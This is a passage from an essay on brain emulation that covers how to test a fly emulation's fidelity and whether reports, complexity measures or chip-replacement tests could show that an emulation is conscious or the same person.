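The Carboncopies Foundation would judge a fly emulation by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing a task. One example is the fly's internal compass, a ring of neurons in which a patch of activity moves round as the fly turns. Researchers could turn the virtual fly and check whether the patch moves by the right amount, then see whether it stays in place in the dark. They could also move the patch themselves and check whether the virtual fly changes course as a real one does.

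These tests are much better than checking whether the emulation reaches a banana. But requiring every neuron to fire in the same pattern would be too strict, since even a single fly's neural activity varies from one occasion to the next.

In its own post, Eon Systems accepted many of the technical criticisms. It listed the missing chemistry and learning, admitted that its small set of output neurons couldn't produce a fly's full range of behaviour, and said that the result didn't prove that structure alone was enough. It also promised a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads. Andregg defended the word "upload", telling The Verge that he didn't see uploading as all or nothing. He is right that fidelity comes in degrees, but the public can't learn the degree from the word "upload". By his usage, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a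 body.

A newer connectome has removed one of the obstacles by covering a male fly's nerve cord as well as its brain. It includes over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Modellers can now try to send signals through the fly's own nerve cord instead of handing them to a pre-trained walking program. But they still have to connect the nerve cord to the muscles and supply the properties that a connectome doesn't show. In September 2026, Mineault reviewed demonstrations that used the new map and concluded that getting an intact connectome to control a body through its own senses was still a research problem. Some of the demonstrations relied on so much additional trained software that the connectome made little difference.

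Researchers could easily test whether the connectome matters by running the same virtual fly with the real connectome, with a shuffled one, and with a few simple rules such as "groom if dusty" in its place. If all three flies behave alike, the connectome isn't responsible for the behaviour. Shiu and colleagues ran this kind of control when they shuffled the brain's connections, but Eon's post doesn't report one for the fly with a body.

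### Testing for one particular fly

Even a model that passed all these tests might only be a good model of flies in general. To count as a copy of a particular fly, it must resemble that fly more than it resembles other flies.

Researchers could test whether emulations preserve a memory that the original animals learned. They could train ten flies, choosing at random for each one whether to pair an electric shock with smell A or smell B. They would check that each fly had learned to avoid the smell paired with the shock, scan its brain, and give the scan to modellers who didn't know which smell that was. The modellers would build an emulation from each scan, expose it to both smells, and see which one it avoided. Someone guessing would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts.

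The modellers would also have to settle their methods before seeing any of the answers, or they could adjust the model until it avoided the right smells. They should also test the emulations on smells that resemble the trained one, because a program could identify the right smell by detecting a chemical trace of learning in the scan, without reproducing the fly's memory. A real fly avoids similar smells to some degree, and the emulation should avoid them about as much.

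The 2024 fly model may not be able to pass even the simpler version. Its connection strengths are based on synapse counts, so if learning changes the strength of existing synapses but not their number, two flies with opposite memories could produce identical models.

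## Can behaviour or brain measurements show that an emulation is conscious?

Suppose an emulation has passed every test of fidelity. It answers questions as the original person would have, and when researchers disturb one emulated neuron, the others react as that person's neurons did. When asked whether it is conscious, it says yes.

A faithful emulation would say it is conscious if asked, because the original person would. People who think the emulation is conscious and people who think it feels nothing both expect a yes, so the answer doesn't help decide between them.

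### Why fidelity has a ceiling

Someone might give a faithful emulation a 0.6 chance of being conscious, or odds of 3 to 2. If the emulation then says it is conscious, the odds stay at 3 to 2, because it was equally likely to say so whether or not it is conscious. A tearful plea not to be switched off wouldn't change the odds either, if the original would have made the same plea.

Laboratory work can still raise her overall confidence, because she may doubt that the copy is faithful. If an unfaithful copy preserves nothing of the mind, then

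P(conscious) = P(faithful) × P(conscious if faithful)

| Chance that the copy is faithful | Chance that a faithful copy is conscious | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Years of better scanning and testing might move her from the first row to the third, nearly quintupling her estimate, but no amount of such work would raise it above 0.6.

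Assuming that an unfaithful copy preserves nothing is strict, since a slightly faulty emulation might have slightly faulty experiences. If she gives unfaithful copies a 0.3 chance of being conscious, the first row becomes 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36, and the third becomes 0.585. The result still can't exceed 0.6 unless she thinks an unfaithful copy is more likely to be conscious than a faithful one.

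The 0.6 is only an example. A biological naturalist might start at 0.05, and a perfect emulation would not change his estimate. The starting figure also assumes that the emulation works, so it already takes into account that any critics who expected a malfunction were wrong.

### Could her friends tell the difference?

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a "personalized" version, in which people who know the original person try to tell whether the answers come from that person or from the emulation.

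This test is hard to arrange because the scan destroys the original. Researchers would have to interview her before the scan, put similar questions to the emulation, and show her friends both sets of answers. The questions can't be identical, because the emulation will remember the interview and could reveal itself by mentioning it. If ten friends each judge ten pairs of answers, guessing would get about 50 of the 100 right, and a score close to that would mean they can't tell the two apart.

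Such a result would be good evidence for level 6a on the 2008 ladder, but not for experience, because the test does not depend on how the answers are produced.

### Block's table of conversations

The philosopher Ned Block argued in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) that a machine could pass Turing's test with about as much intelligence as a toaster. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into a test of fixed length, say an hour. The judge types a sentence, and the machine finds a conversation that starts with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on.

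Nobody could build Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a stored list of possible conversations. Even with a vocabulary of only 850 words, there are 850²⁰⁰, or about 10⁵⁸⁶, possible conversations of twenty ten-word remarks, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any machine of a practical size has to work out its replies somehow, so a long and varied test is still decent evidence that a speaker is doing more than looking them up. Block's example shows only that a speaker's intelligence depends on how it produces its replies, not on the replies themselves.

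His argument was about intelligence, but it also applies to consciousness. It counts against behaviourism, which is concerned only with inputs and outputs, but not against functionalism, which also requires internal states with the right causal relations to one another, as Block explains in *Troubles with Functionalism*. A faithful emulation has those relations, unlike the table. But someone who interacts with the emulation only through a screen can't check this and has to trust whoever ran the fidelity tests.

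### Where does talk about consciousness come from?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, replies to the giant lookup table (GLUT) by asking where it came from. (GAZP stands for his "generalized anti-zombie principle".) Almost every possible table would produce gibberish. A table that outputs philosophy papers about its inner life would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something selected it, so Yudkowsky looks for what selected it.

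If programmers filled in the table by running a model of somebody's brain on every possible input, the model did the thinking and the table only passes on the results. Yudkowsky compares the table to a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a person is on the other end. If the programmers instead made tables at random and picked one that sounded human, the consciousness was in whatever did the picking. He allows that a table which sounded human by pure chance wouldn't be conscious. He concludes that tracing talk about consciousness back to its source will generally lead to something conscious, though not always to the thing that is talking.

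That qualification is important for an emulation, because its talk about experience comes from a scan of a person who did have experiences. So the principle would hold even if the emulation felt nothing.

Unlike a phone, which passes on sentences that somebody else has put together, an emulation puts together its own, by the same steps as the original brain. If experience consists of those steps, the emulation has it. A critic can answer that a beating heart and an electric pump both move blood, but only the heart does it with muscle. She can accept that experience causes what people say and hold that something other than experience does the same job in the emulation. But she then has to explain how a substitute without any experience could produce every remark that experience produces.

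In "Experimental Methods for Unraveling the Mind–Body Problem" (2014), Victor Argonov proposed that a deterministic machine must be conscious if it comes up with the philosophical puzzles about consciousness by itself, such as why red looks the way it does. To rule out ideas learned from others, the machine must have no built-in knowledge of these puzzles, must never have heard anyone discuss them, and must contain no models of other creatures, since such models might carry information about those creatures' experience. Failing the test would be inconclusive, because a conscious machine might lack the intelligence or interest to do philosophy.

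An emulated adult isn't eligible for Argonov's test, because she has heard people talk about their feelings all her life and because the emulation is itself a model of another creature. Researchers could try to get round the first problem by emulating a newborn and bringing it up among people who never mention experience. But if it asked one day why red looks red, a biological child with the same brain and upbringing would have asked too, so a faithful emulation would ask whether or not it was conscious. The question therefore wouldn't show that the emulation is conscious, though the test might be useful for a machine that isn't based on human brains.

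### What are an emulation's reports good for?

A chatbot trained on human writing can also claim to be conscious, because its training rewarded it for producing the sort of text people write, and people often write about what they feel. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if a program remixes human talk, the consciousness of the people who supplied the talk is enough to explain what the program produces.

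An emulation claims to be conscious because its makers copied the mechanism that makes a person talk, not because anyone trained it to sound like a person. This doesn't change the odds of 3 to 2, but it makes the emulation's reports much more informative if it turns out to be conscious.

When a person says "my tooth aches", certain activity in her pain system causes both the ache and the sentence. If functionalism is true, an emulation of her has the same activity, the same ache and the same reason for mentioning it, so we can trust its report about as much as hers. We can learn from the report what the emulation feels, when the feeling started and whether an emulated painkiller has helped. By contrast, a chatbot's "my tooth aches" might have little to do with its experiences, even if it were conscious, because its training text would lead it to the same words anyway.

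An emulation's reports can help us distinguish one experience from another, but only if we assume that it has experiences and that nobody has tampered with it. If a company trained its emulations to sound contented, or to deny that they feel anything, it would destroy the match with the original that made their reports useful as evidence.

### The unfolding argument

If behaviour can't show whether an emulation is conscious, a theory of consciousness might. Researchers could test the theory on people, who can say what they experience, and then apply it to the emulation. In "The unfolding argument" (2019), Adrien Doerig and colleagues argue that tests on people can't confirm theories, such as integrated information theory, on which consciousness depends on a system's causal structure and not just on what it does.

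Their argument starts from the fact that any network with loops has a loop-free counterpart with the same inputs and outputs, like the unfolded circuit in the earlier example of the two-part machine. Suppose that, according to some theory, consciousness requires loops. A researcher scans a volunteer's brain, finds the loops, and predicts that the volunteer sees a face. The volunteer says she does, so the theory passes the test. If her brain were replaced with its unfolded counterpart, it would also say that it sees a face, but the theory would predict that it sees nothing.

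The theory's supporters can then either accept the report, in which case the theory is false, or reject it as mistaken. But if they reject it, reports can't count against the theory, and the researcher was using reports to test it. Looking inside the two systems doesn't help, because everyone already agrees that they differ internally and disagrees only about whether the difference affects experience.

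In "Falsification and consciousness" (2021), Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel extended the argument to almost every theory of consciousness. They describe an experiment on consciousness as a comparison between a prediction and an inference. The researcher derives the prediction from a theory and from data about what is going on inside the subject, and she draws the inference from what the subject says or does. If the inside can change while the reports stay the same, she can substitute a system that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts a different experience. The inference stays the same, so it can't match the prediction for both systems, and the theory fails for at least one of them. If the inside *can't* change without the reports changing too, prediction and inference never disagree, and no experiment could refute the theory. Strict behaviourism is like this, because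 it predicts experience from the same behaviour that the researcher uses to infer it.

Global workspace theory, according to which we are conscious of whatever the brain broadcasts widely to its specialised parts, has the same difficulty. A lookup table that reproduces the volunteer's reports has no workspace, so the theory predicts that it has no experience. Kleiner and Hoel think a theory can avoid this difficulty by tying reports to what happens inside the system loosely enough to be testable, but not so loosely that a substitution is always possible.

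One reply is that scientists can test a theory on human brains, where reports and mechanisms change together, and then trust it in cases they can't test, as physicists trust general relativity to describe the inside of a black hole. Nobody is going to build an unfolded brain anyway, because unfolding 86 billion neurons for one hour, in one-millisecond steps, would take 3.6 million copies of each neuron, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ in all.

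This is a reasonable way to defend the theories as science, but it doesn't help much with emulations. An emulation on an ordinary computer is a substitution of the kind Kleiner and Hoel describe, because it gives the same reports as a brain but has a different physical structure. Unlike the unfolded brain, it is something somebody might build. If someone did, supporters of integrated information theory would have to tell an articulate, apparently sane person that her reports are not evidence that she is conscious.

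Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied in 2020 that the unfolding argument assumes behaviourism by treating reports as the only evidence about experience. Supporters of integrated information theory can also appeal to the features that everyone finds in their own experience. This is real evidence, but each of us has it only about ourselves. To apply it to an emulation, a theorist must infer which physical structure it implies, and critics dispute that inference.

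Kanai and Ma reply that researchers can tell the two systems apart by holding one internal part fixed, as with the toy machine. They therefore think the unfolding argument refutes functionalism based only on inputs and outputs, and causal theories based only on what actually happens in a run, but not a theory that includes the effects of interventions. They are right that the two systems differ. But an intervention shows how a system responds, not what it feels, and Kanai and Ma leave open whether the lasting internal part that the unfolded circuit lacks matters to consciousness.

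### Measuring complexity with a magnetic pulse

Doctors face a practical version of this problem with patients who are awake but don't respond to anything. In 2013, Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced one of the best measures for such patients, the perturbational complexity index, which doesn't require the patient to say or do anything.

The doctor holds a magnetic coil against the patient's head and repeatedly sends a brief pulse into the cortex while electrodes on the scalp record the response. A computer averages the recordings and estimates which areas of the cortex responded at each moment. It writes 1 for every place and time with a clear response and 0 for the rest, then measures how hard the resulting pattern is to compress.

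To compress a sequence, the computer reads it from left to right and cuts off a piece as soon as that piece differs from everything that came before it.

| Sequence | Pieces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 000000000000 | 0, 00000000000 | 2 |
| 010101010101 | 0, 1, 0101010101 | 3 |
| 011010001110 | 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 0 | 6 |

More pieces mean a more complex response. The computer adjusts the count for the overall amount of activity, which gives an index between 0 and 1. The index is low if the pulse affects only one small area, because most of the pattern is 0s, or if the whole cortex responds in the same way at once, because the pattern repeats itself. A high index requires a response that spreads widely and differs from place to place. Integrated information theory inspired this requirement, though the index is far simpler than the theory's own measure.

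Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index in 2016 on 150 people who could say whether they had been experiencing anything. Some were awake, and others described their experience, or the lack of it, after waking from sleep or anaesthesia. Ketamine was particularly useful because people on high doses don't respond but often report vivid dreams afterwards. A threshold of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious without error.

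The team then tested brain-injured patients. Of the 38 who showed small but definite signs of consciousness, 36 scored above the threshold, as did 9 of the 43 who showed none. These nine may have been conscious but unable to show it, although doctors can't confirm this by asking them. The inference is still fairly good, because the patients' brains, though damaged, are the same kind of thing as the brains the team used to calibrate the index.

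### What would the index show for an emulation?

Researchers could measure the index in an emulation by calculating the currents that a magnetic pulse would set up in the emulated cortex, letting the activity spread, and working out what electrodes on an emulated scalp would record. A faithful emulation will match the original's score, so if a woman scored 0.5 when awake, her emulation will score about 0.5 when awake and below 0.31 under an emulated anaesthetic. A low score while the emulation was conversing would mean that the copy was faulty. A high score would not help decide whether the emulation is conscious, because both sides expect one from a faithful copy.

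The other option is to measure the computer. A magnetic pulse strong enough to affect a chip would probably only crash it, but engineers could flip some bits in a controlled way and record which circuits behaved differently afterwards. It isn't clear what the result would mean, because the threshold of 0.31 comes from recordings made with electrodes on people's scalps, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a processor. The score would also depend on which circuits the engineers treated as separate places and how finely they divided up time.

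If they agreed on all this and the computer scored low, a supporter of integrated information theory would take the score as confirmation that the hardware isn't conscious. A functionalist would say that they had measured the wrong level, as if they had measured individual molecules in a brain. The score might also stay the same whether the emulated woman was awake or anaesthetised, which is quite possible if the program updates every neuron in the same way at every step. The functionalist would take this as proof that the measurement had failed to detect her consciousness, while the supporter of integrated information theory would take it as proof that she was never conscious.

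### Setting two theories against each other

Measurements on an emulation need a theory to interpret them, so the 0.6 can only change if something changes how much we believe the theories. The largest attempt to test two of them directly is the Cogitate Consortium's "Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness", published in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the experiments and on which results would count against their theories, and independent teams collected the data.

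The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes that some patients already had inside their skulls for medical reasons. The two theories differed on three points.

| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the content of the experience? | The prefrontal cortex has to represent it | The back of the cortex is enough | Both regions represented the kind of picture, but the prefrontal cortex represented other features poorly |
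| What happens while the picture stays on? | A burst of activity when it appears and another when it goes | Activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the picture | Some activity at the back did last, and the second burst was mostly missing |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, throughout | Some frontal and visual areas synchronised, but the back did not keep it up |

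Each theory got something right but failed on a point that its supporters had called important. The test was also limited by its design, because everyone could see the pictures clearly. It therefore compared different experiences with each other rather than experience with its absence. Defenders of a theory can also blame a missing signal on the instruments, particularly if the theory predicts a brief signal.

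A more decisive study could still change the 0.6. For example, our undecided person might divide her belief among four views, and an experiment might then turn out as workspace theory predicted.

| View | Her belief before | Chance of this result on that view | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace, in any material | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Other functionalist views | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Integrated information theory | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
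| Biological views | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

On the first two views, a faithful emulation on an ordinary computer is conscious, and on the others it isn't. The products add up to 0.53, and the first two make up 0.39 of that, so her probability that the emulation is conscious rises from 0.6 to 0.39 ÷ 0.53, or 0.74. If the result had favoured integrated information theory to the same degree, her probability would have fallen to 0.45. No improvement in the emulation could have produced these large changes. The 2025 results counted against both theories, so they would change her probability very little.

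But the table overstates what such experiments can show, because it assumes that no biological view involves a workspace. Someone could believe that consciousness is a workspace made of living neurons. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports a suggestion of this general kind from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that experience might come from the way neurons convert information between electrical and chemical form. Someone who believes in a living workspace would expect the same result as the functionalist in the first row. If all the biological views are like this, the last product rises from 0.10 to 0.16, and the 0.6 rises only to 0.66. Although every participant's brain is made of neurons, such experiments are still worth doing because they help modellers decide what to copy.

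### How should people treat an emulation in the meantime?

Scientists will probably emulate mice and rats before they emulate people, and they will want to experiment on the emulations. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. The principle, as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is that we should "assume that any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original" and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, rules that forbid a painful experiment on a rat should also forbid it on an emulated rat.

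The principle doesn't require anyone to believe that the emulation is conscious. If there is a 0.12 chance that emulated rats feel anything, running 1,000 painful experiments on them causes as much suffering on average as running 120 on real rats. The precautions may also be easy to take, since a programmer can block an emulated pain signal without a drug's side effects. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a summary from the journal's publisher, lists among Sandberg's questions whether emulations will be accurate enough to be useful in research and whether they can suffer. The two are connected, because an emulated rat is useful for studying pain only if it reproduces what a real rat's brain does in pain, which is also when there is most reason to worry that it suffers.

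One objection to the principle is that it ignores how likely the emulation is to suffer. It treats an emulated rat exactly like a real one, whether the chance is 0.12 or 0.57. But researchers may use the emulated rat instead of a real one, which almost certainly does suffer. If the chance is 0.57, each replacement reduces the expected suffering by about two fifths, and a rule that makes emulated rats as troublesome to use as real ones removes much of the reason to switch. A rule that made protection proportional to the chance of suffering would allow more experiments on emulations than on animals, while still requiring painkillers. However, nobody can calculate the proportion with any confidence, and people who want to run an experiment are likely to settle on a low one.

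It is also unclear whether the principle covers very simple simulations. Sandberg has worried about CyberChild, a simulated infant with only 21 neurons in each region of its brain. It isn't a copy of a particular brain, so there is no original whose treatment could guide how we treat it.

It is also uncertain how the analogy applies to death. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that an emulation could be destroyed and restored from a backup, losing only its memories since the backup. He thought this partial death might not be as bad as an ordinary one, since much of what makes death bad is that it permanently ends someone's experience and identity.

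Sandberg wanted emulated people to have strict privacy, and either legal protection for the hardware they run on or ownership of it, because the hardware is in a sense their body. Chomanski doubts such laws would be enough, since the officials who enforce them may be no more trustworthy than the people who run the emulations. He would rather let emulations earn money and hire competing firms to protect them, but he admits an emulated cat couldn't do this.

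The principle could also be expensive to follow. The first human emulations may well be faulty, and some could be confused or in distress. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's warning that if we may not switch off a human patient in that condition, we may not switch off the emulation either, and laboratories could end up caring for many emulated patients with no realistic hope of a cure. Unlike a human patient, an emulation could be paused and stored at little cost until somebody knew how to repair it. Medical ethicists have not had to decide whether it would be wrong never to restart it.

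## Could the emulated person find out from the inside?

An emulated woman wakes in a virtual bedroom and says that the emulation worked. She sees yellow curtains, remembers the clinic, and feels like herself. Outsiders learn little from her saying so, because a faithful copy would say it whether or not it had worked. But she seems better placed than they are to find out, because she can introspect rather than infer her experience from her words.

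But introspection is a brain process. In the original woman, it detected activity elsewhere in her brain and produced judgements such as "I can see yellow curtains". The scan copied that process along with everything else. The copied process will reach the same judgement from the same emulated signals, whether or not any experience accompanies them, so even her private conviction would be the same whichever theory is true.

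An emulated person may still be able to know that she is conscious. Many philosophers think we know our experiences by having them, not by inferring them from our judgements. If they are right, an unconscious emulation isn't fooled about being conscious, since it has no subject who could be fooled, while a conscious emulation knows that she is conscious. But she can't pass that knowledge on to anyone who is still deciding whether to have a scan.

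Even a conscious emulation might be unable to tell whether the colours she sees had changed since the scan. Van Heuveln and colleagues argued that the same circuits may supply both those colours and the ones she remembers.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a thought experiment in which surgeons replace Giulio Tononi's neurons with digital equivalents. Twin Tononi behaves just as Tononi would, so he insists that he is conscious while defending integrated information theory, which implies that he isn't. If he learns that his neurons are digital, he must refuse to believe it, stop claiming to be conscious, or stop rejecting functionalism. The biological Tononi would have reacted the same way to the same news, so even a conversion to functionalism would be no evidence for it. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* expected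 a similar effect, in which emulations of people with philosophical doubts about emulation would be unhappy to learn what they were running on, unless the originals had already made their peace with the idea.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposed replacing only part of the brain, so that the person reporting on the new material is still mostly biological. In her test, set in 2045, surgeons replace a part responsible for some aspect of consciousness with a microchip while the patient is awake (Schneider 2016). The patient will probably notice if part of her visual field disappears. One failure might be the engineers' fault, but if they tried for years and never succeeded, perhaps we should conclude that the material can't support experience. If the chips work, the material is suitable, although a machine made of them might still have the wrong organisation for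 consciousness.

*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes the fuller version in Schneider's book *Artificial You* (2019). Surgeons replace the whole brain with chips, one part at a time. The patient introspects after each step, and the surgeons stop if she reports a loss. Schneider would trust the report of a person who had just had one small part replaced, but not a fully silicon brain's claim to be conscious. Each chip therefore has to be smaller than any region the theories under consideration treat as the basis of consciousness.

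Chalmers's fading-qualia argument involves the same surgery, but he assumes that the patient's reports never change, whereas Schneider hopes to learn from whether they do.

Udell and Schwitzgebel use a toy example to show why it is difficult to find out from the inside. Suppose a region called B normally hosts the experience of thirst. When the patient introspects, another part of her brain sends B a query and gets a signal back. A surgeon suppresses B and connects a chip that sends the same signal. The patient checks carefully, judges that she is still thirsty, and says so. She would do this whether or not the chip supports any experience of thirst.

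| Chip's signals to the rest of the brain | If silicon can support experience | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the neurons' | She reports thirst | She reports thirst |
| Different from the neurons' | She may report a change | She may report a change |

A perfect replacement leaves her report unchanged, so a changed report shows that the replacement was imperfect. She can't learn from either result whether her mind was preserved.

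Schneider doesn't expect real chips to match neurons exactly, so a long record of failures is possible. If the chips sent every signal that engineers knew how to measure and patients still went partly blind, that would suggest that neurons affect the rest of the brain in some way the engineers had missed, perhaps through a chemical or an electric field. The engineers could then look for it and try to build it in.

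Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, divide biological views of consciousness by whether a machine could process information just as a brain does. On Type B views, it couldn't, because living tissue can process information in ways that nothing else can, and consciousness depends on that. If chips persistently failed to do what brain tissue does, Type B views would gain some support, though experimenters would also have to show that the missing ability matters for consciousness. On Type A views, a machine could process information just as a brain does, but only the brain would be conscious. No experiment could support a Type A view, because a patient with a perfect chip would give the same answers as they would with living tissue. Klatzmann and Doerig allow that a Type A view could be true, but call it "scientifically inert".

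Their argument counts equally against functionalists, who can't use the patient's unchanged answers to show that she still feels thirst. A laboratory choosing experiments may sensibly avoid Type A views, but a patient deciding whether to replace her brain needs to know whether one of them is true.

Klatzmann and Doerig think real cases are getting closer. Researchers have produced simple visual experiences in a blind patient through electrodes implanted in the visual cortex, and they know about these experiences only from the patient's reports. According to Klatzmann and Doerig, anyone with a Type A view must doubt those reports. This seems too strong, because the electrodes stimulated living neurons, and someone with a Type A view can say that those neurons produced the experiences. A device that took over the visual cortex's function would be a much better example.

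### Who would the chip test convince?

Udell and Schwitzgebel's main criticism is that the test has an "audience problem". Optimists about silicon already believe a fully replaced brain would be conscious, so they don't need the test. Sceptics do need it, but have no good reason to accept its result.

Suppose the replacement takes 100 steps. If the patient says after step 100 that she is conscious, a sceptic won't believe her. It's hard to see why the sceptic should believe her after step 99, when only one small part of her brain is still biological, or after step 90. Schneider's test could still work if any loss of consciousness came early, while introspection was reliable, but Udell and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume that it would. They add that people sometimes make a mistake more easily when a change is gradual. The thirst example is a bigger problem for the test, because the report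 is unreliable after a single step.

The test still fails even if introspection can't be wrong. Some philosophers hold that it can't, because a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about. A sceptic who agrees will say that at some point the patient stopped introspecting and some other process began producing the same sentences.

Schneider answered a related objection in 2016, in an exchange on Schwitzgebel's blog about whether a chip could make a patient falsely believe that she was still having an experience. Schneider called such devices "sham qualia chips" and thought that building one would take a deliberate and expensive effort, so the researchers would know that it was a sham. Schwitzgebel wasn't sure that a sham chip would be harder to make than a real one.

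Udell and Schwitzgebel's later criticism assumes that nobody builds a deliberate sham. An honest engineer tries to make a chip that sends the rest of the brain whatever signals the old region sent. If silicon can't support experience, her chip will mislead the patient as thoroughly as a sham would, and neither she nor the patient will know. Schneider's reply therefore doesn't answer this version of the objection.

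One of the blog's readers argued that if introspection is the only final test of an experience, nobody has grounds for calling a chip's qualia a sham when they pass every internal check. This position is consistent, but it comes close to treating an experience as nothing more than the judgement that one is having it, and anyone who believes that doesn't need surgery to test the chip.

Another reader pointed out that a failed test is also ambiguous, because the chip might have experiences separate from the patient's. She wouldn't notice them, just as she wouldn't notice if part of someone else's brain were conscious.

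Udell and Schwitzgebel still think gradual replacement could help check fidelity. An emulation made all at once might behave correctly while working differently from the original brain. If surgeons replace one region at a time, each chip has to exchange the right signals with the living tissue around it, so a mistake deep inside the brain has more chances to show up.

### Joining a mechanical hemisphere to a living one

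In a 2014 talk, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, the University of Tokyo neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe proposed replacing half the brain. He based the idea on research into split-brain patients.

Each hemisphere of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field, and a bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum connects the hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut this bundle to treat severe epilepsy. According to the textbook account, a patient can then respond to an object on her left only with her left hand, and to one on her right only with her right hand or in words. Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel prize for this research, concluded that such patients have two independent streams of consciousness.

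Watanabe assumes that an intact brain is similar, with each hemisphere producing the visual experience of its own half of the scene. The abstract of another of his talks, in OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), calls this a "master-master" system. His test depends on this assumption, because if one hemisphere did all the experiencing and the other only supplied information, a volunteer who saw both halves would have shown only that the information arrived. If each hemisphere can experience only its own half, a volunteer who experiences the machine's half has shown that experience occurs in the machine.

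Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* and the website of his laboratory at the University of Tokyo describe the procedure:

1. Researchers map the connections in a dead person's brain and use the map as the starting point for a network of simulated spiking neurons.
2. They train the network, perhaps on a lifetime's worth of video, until it recognises what it sees and its activity resembles that of a mammal's brain.
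3. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles in a living volunteer and insert a flat, two-sided sheet of electrodes. A coating of living tissue encourages the cut fibres to grow onto the sheet, which is meant to read from and write to all the fibres needed to join the two streams.
4. The mechanical hemisphere takes the place of one of the volunteer's own, and the volunteer says whether the left and right halves of the visual field form a single whole.

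All this is still theoretical. Watanabe thinks the hardware could be ready in a decade or so, and expects the training to be harder.

Watanabe argues that no outside observation or measurement can show whether a machine is conscious, so the only remaining method is to connect one to our own brains. If a volunteer connected this way experiences the machine's half of the scene, he thinks we must conclude that the machine has developed a stream of visual consciousness. In *Creating Conscious Machines* (Watanabe, 2024), he hopes to use such tests to find laws of nature that connect brain activity with experience. Researchers would build different candidate mechanisms into the machine and test which ones a volunteer could see with.

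The dilemma for the chip test also seems to apply here. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and it can describe a cup on the person's left because the right hemisphere sends it information about the cup. If a mechanical right hemisphere sends the same signals, the living left hemisphere will describe the same cup and judge that it belongs to a single scene. If the volunteer reports that the left side is missing, the signals must have been wrong. The volunteer's judgement depends on what comes through the electrodes, while the master-master assumption is about where experience happens.

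Watanabe couldn't settle the question by volunteering, although he might reply that he wouldn't need anyone else's report if he could see for himself. If the machine felt nothing, his living hemisphere would still receive the usual signals, and he would still conclude that he could see the whole room. He would be in the same position as the patient with the thirst chip, and equally confident in his conclusion.

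Engineers would at least learn from a negative result which signals a living hemisphere needs to treat the two halves as one scene. The result wouldn't show that the machine was unconscious, since its experience might have failed to join up with the volunteer's.

*Split brain* (2017) also challenges the test's basis. It reports extensive studies of two patients with a completely cut corpus callosum. As expected, they couldn't compare objects across the two halves of the visual field. But the usual rule that each hand can respond only to objects on its own side didn't always hold, and the study concludes that the patients' perception was divided while their consciousness was not. If so, one stream of consciousness can survive the cut, and Sperry's patients no longer show that each hemisphere has its own. Two patients are a small sample, and the surgery leaves other connections deep in the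 brain through which the hemispheres might share information. Still, the master-master assumption needs better support before a positive result could justify Watanabe's conclusion.

### Is the emulation the same person?

Even if everyone agreed that the emulated woman was conscious and that her experience was just like the original's, she might not be the same person. The woman who walked into the clinic may have woken up in the virtual bedroom, or she may have died in the clinic and been replaced by someone who thinks and feels as she did.

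Suppose a clinic scans a woman called Anna, destroying her brain in the process, and runs the scan on two computers. Both emulations remember Anna's childhood and feeling nervous before the scan, and both say that they are Anna. Later, one is reading happily while the other is furious because she has learned that she has a double. They are now two people, since one is furious and the other isn't. If both were identical to Anna, they would be the same person, so they can't both be identical to her.

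Perhaps neither is, or only one is. In that case the other is sincerely mistaken, and she can't discover this by searching her memory, because both have the same memories of Anna's life. Friends who questioned them about it would get equally good answers from each.

Now suppose the clinic runs only one copy. She has the same memories she would have had if the clinic had switched on a second computer, and she is just as sure that she is Anna. If her memories and testimony couldn't show whether she was Anna when she had a double, they can't show it now.

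Defenders of the psychological view of personal identity may object that continuity of memory and character is what makes her Anna, rather than evidence that she is. To deal with doubles, some add that there must be only one continuer. This has the odd result that whether she is Anna would depend on whether somebody has switched on a computer in another city. Others say that survival doesn't require identity, and that Anna lives on as both. Either way, they have to defend their view by argument, since the copies would remember the same things if it were false.

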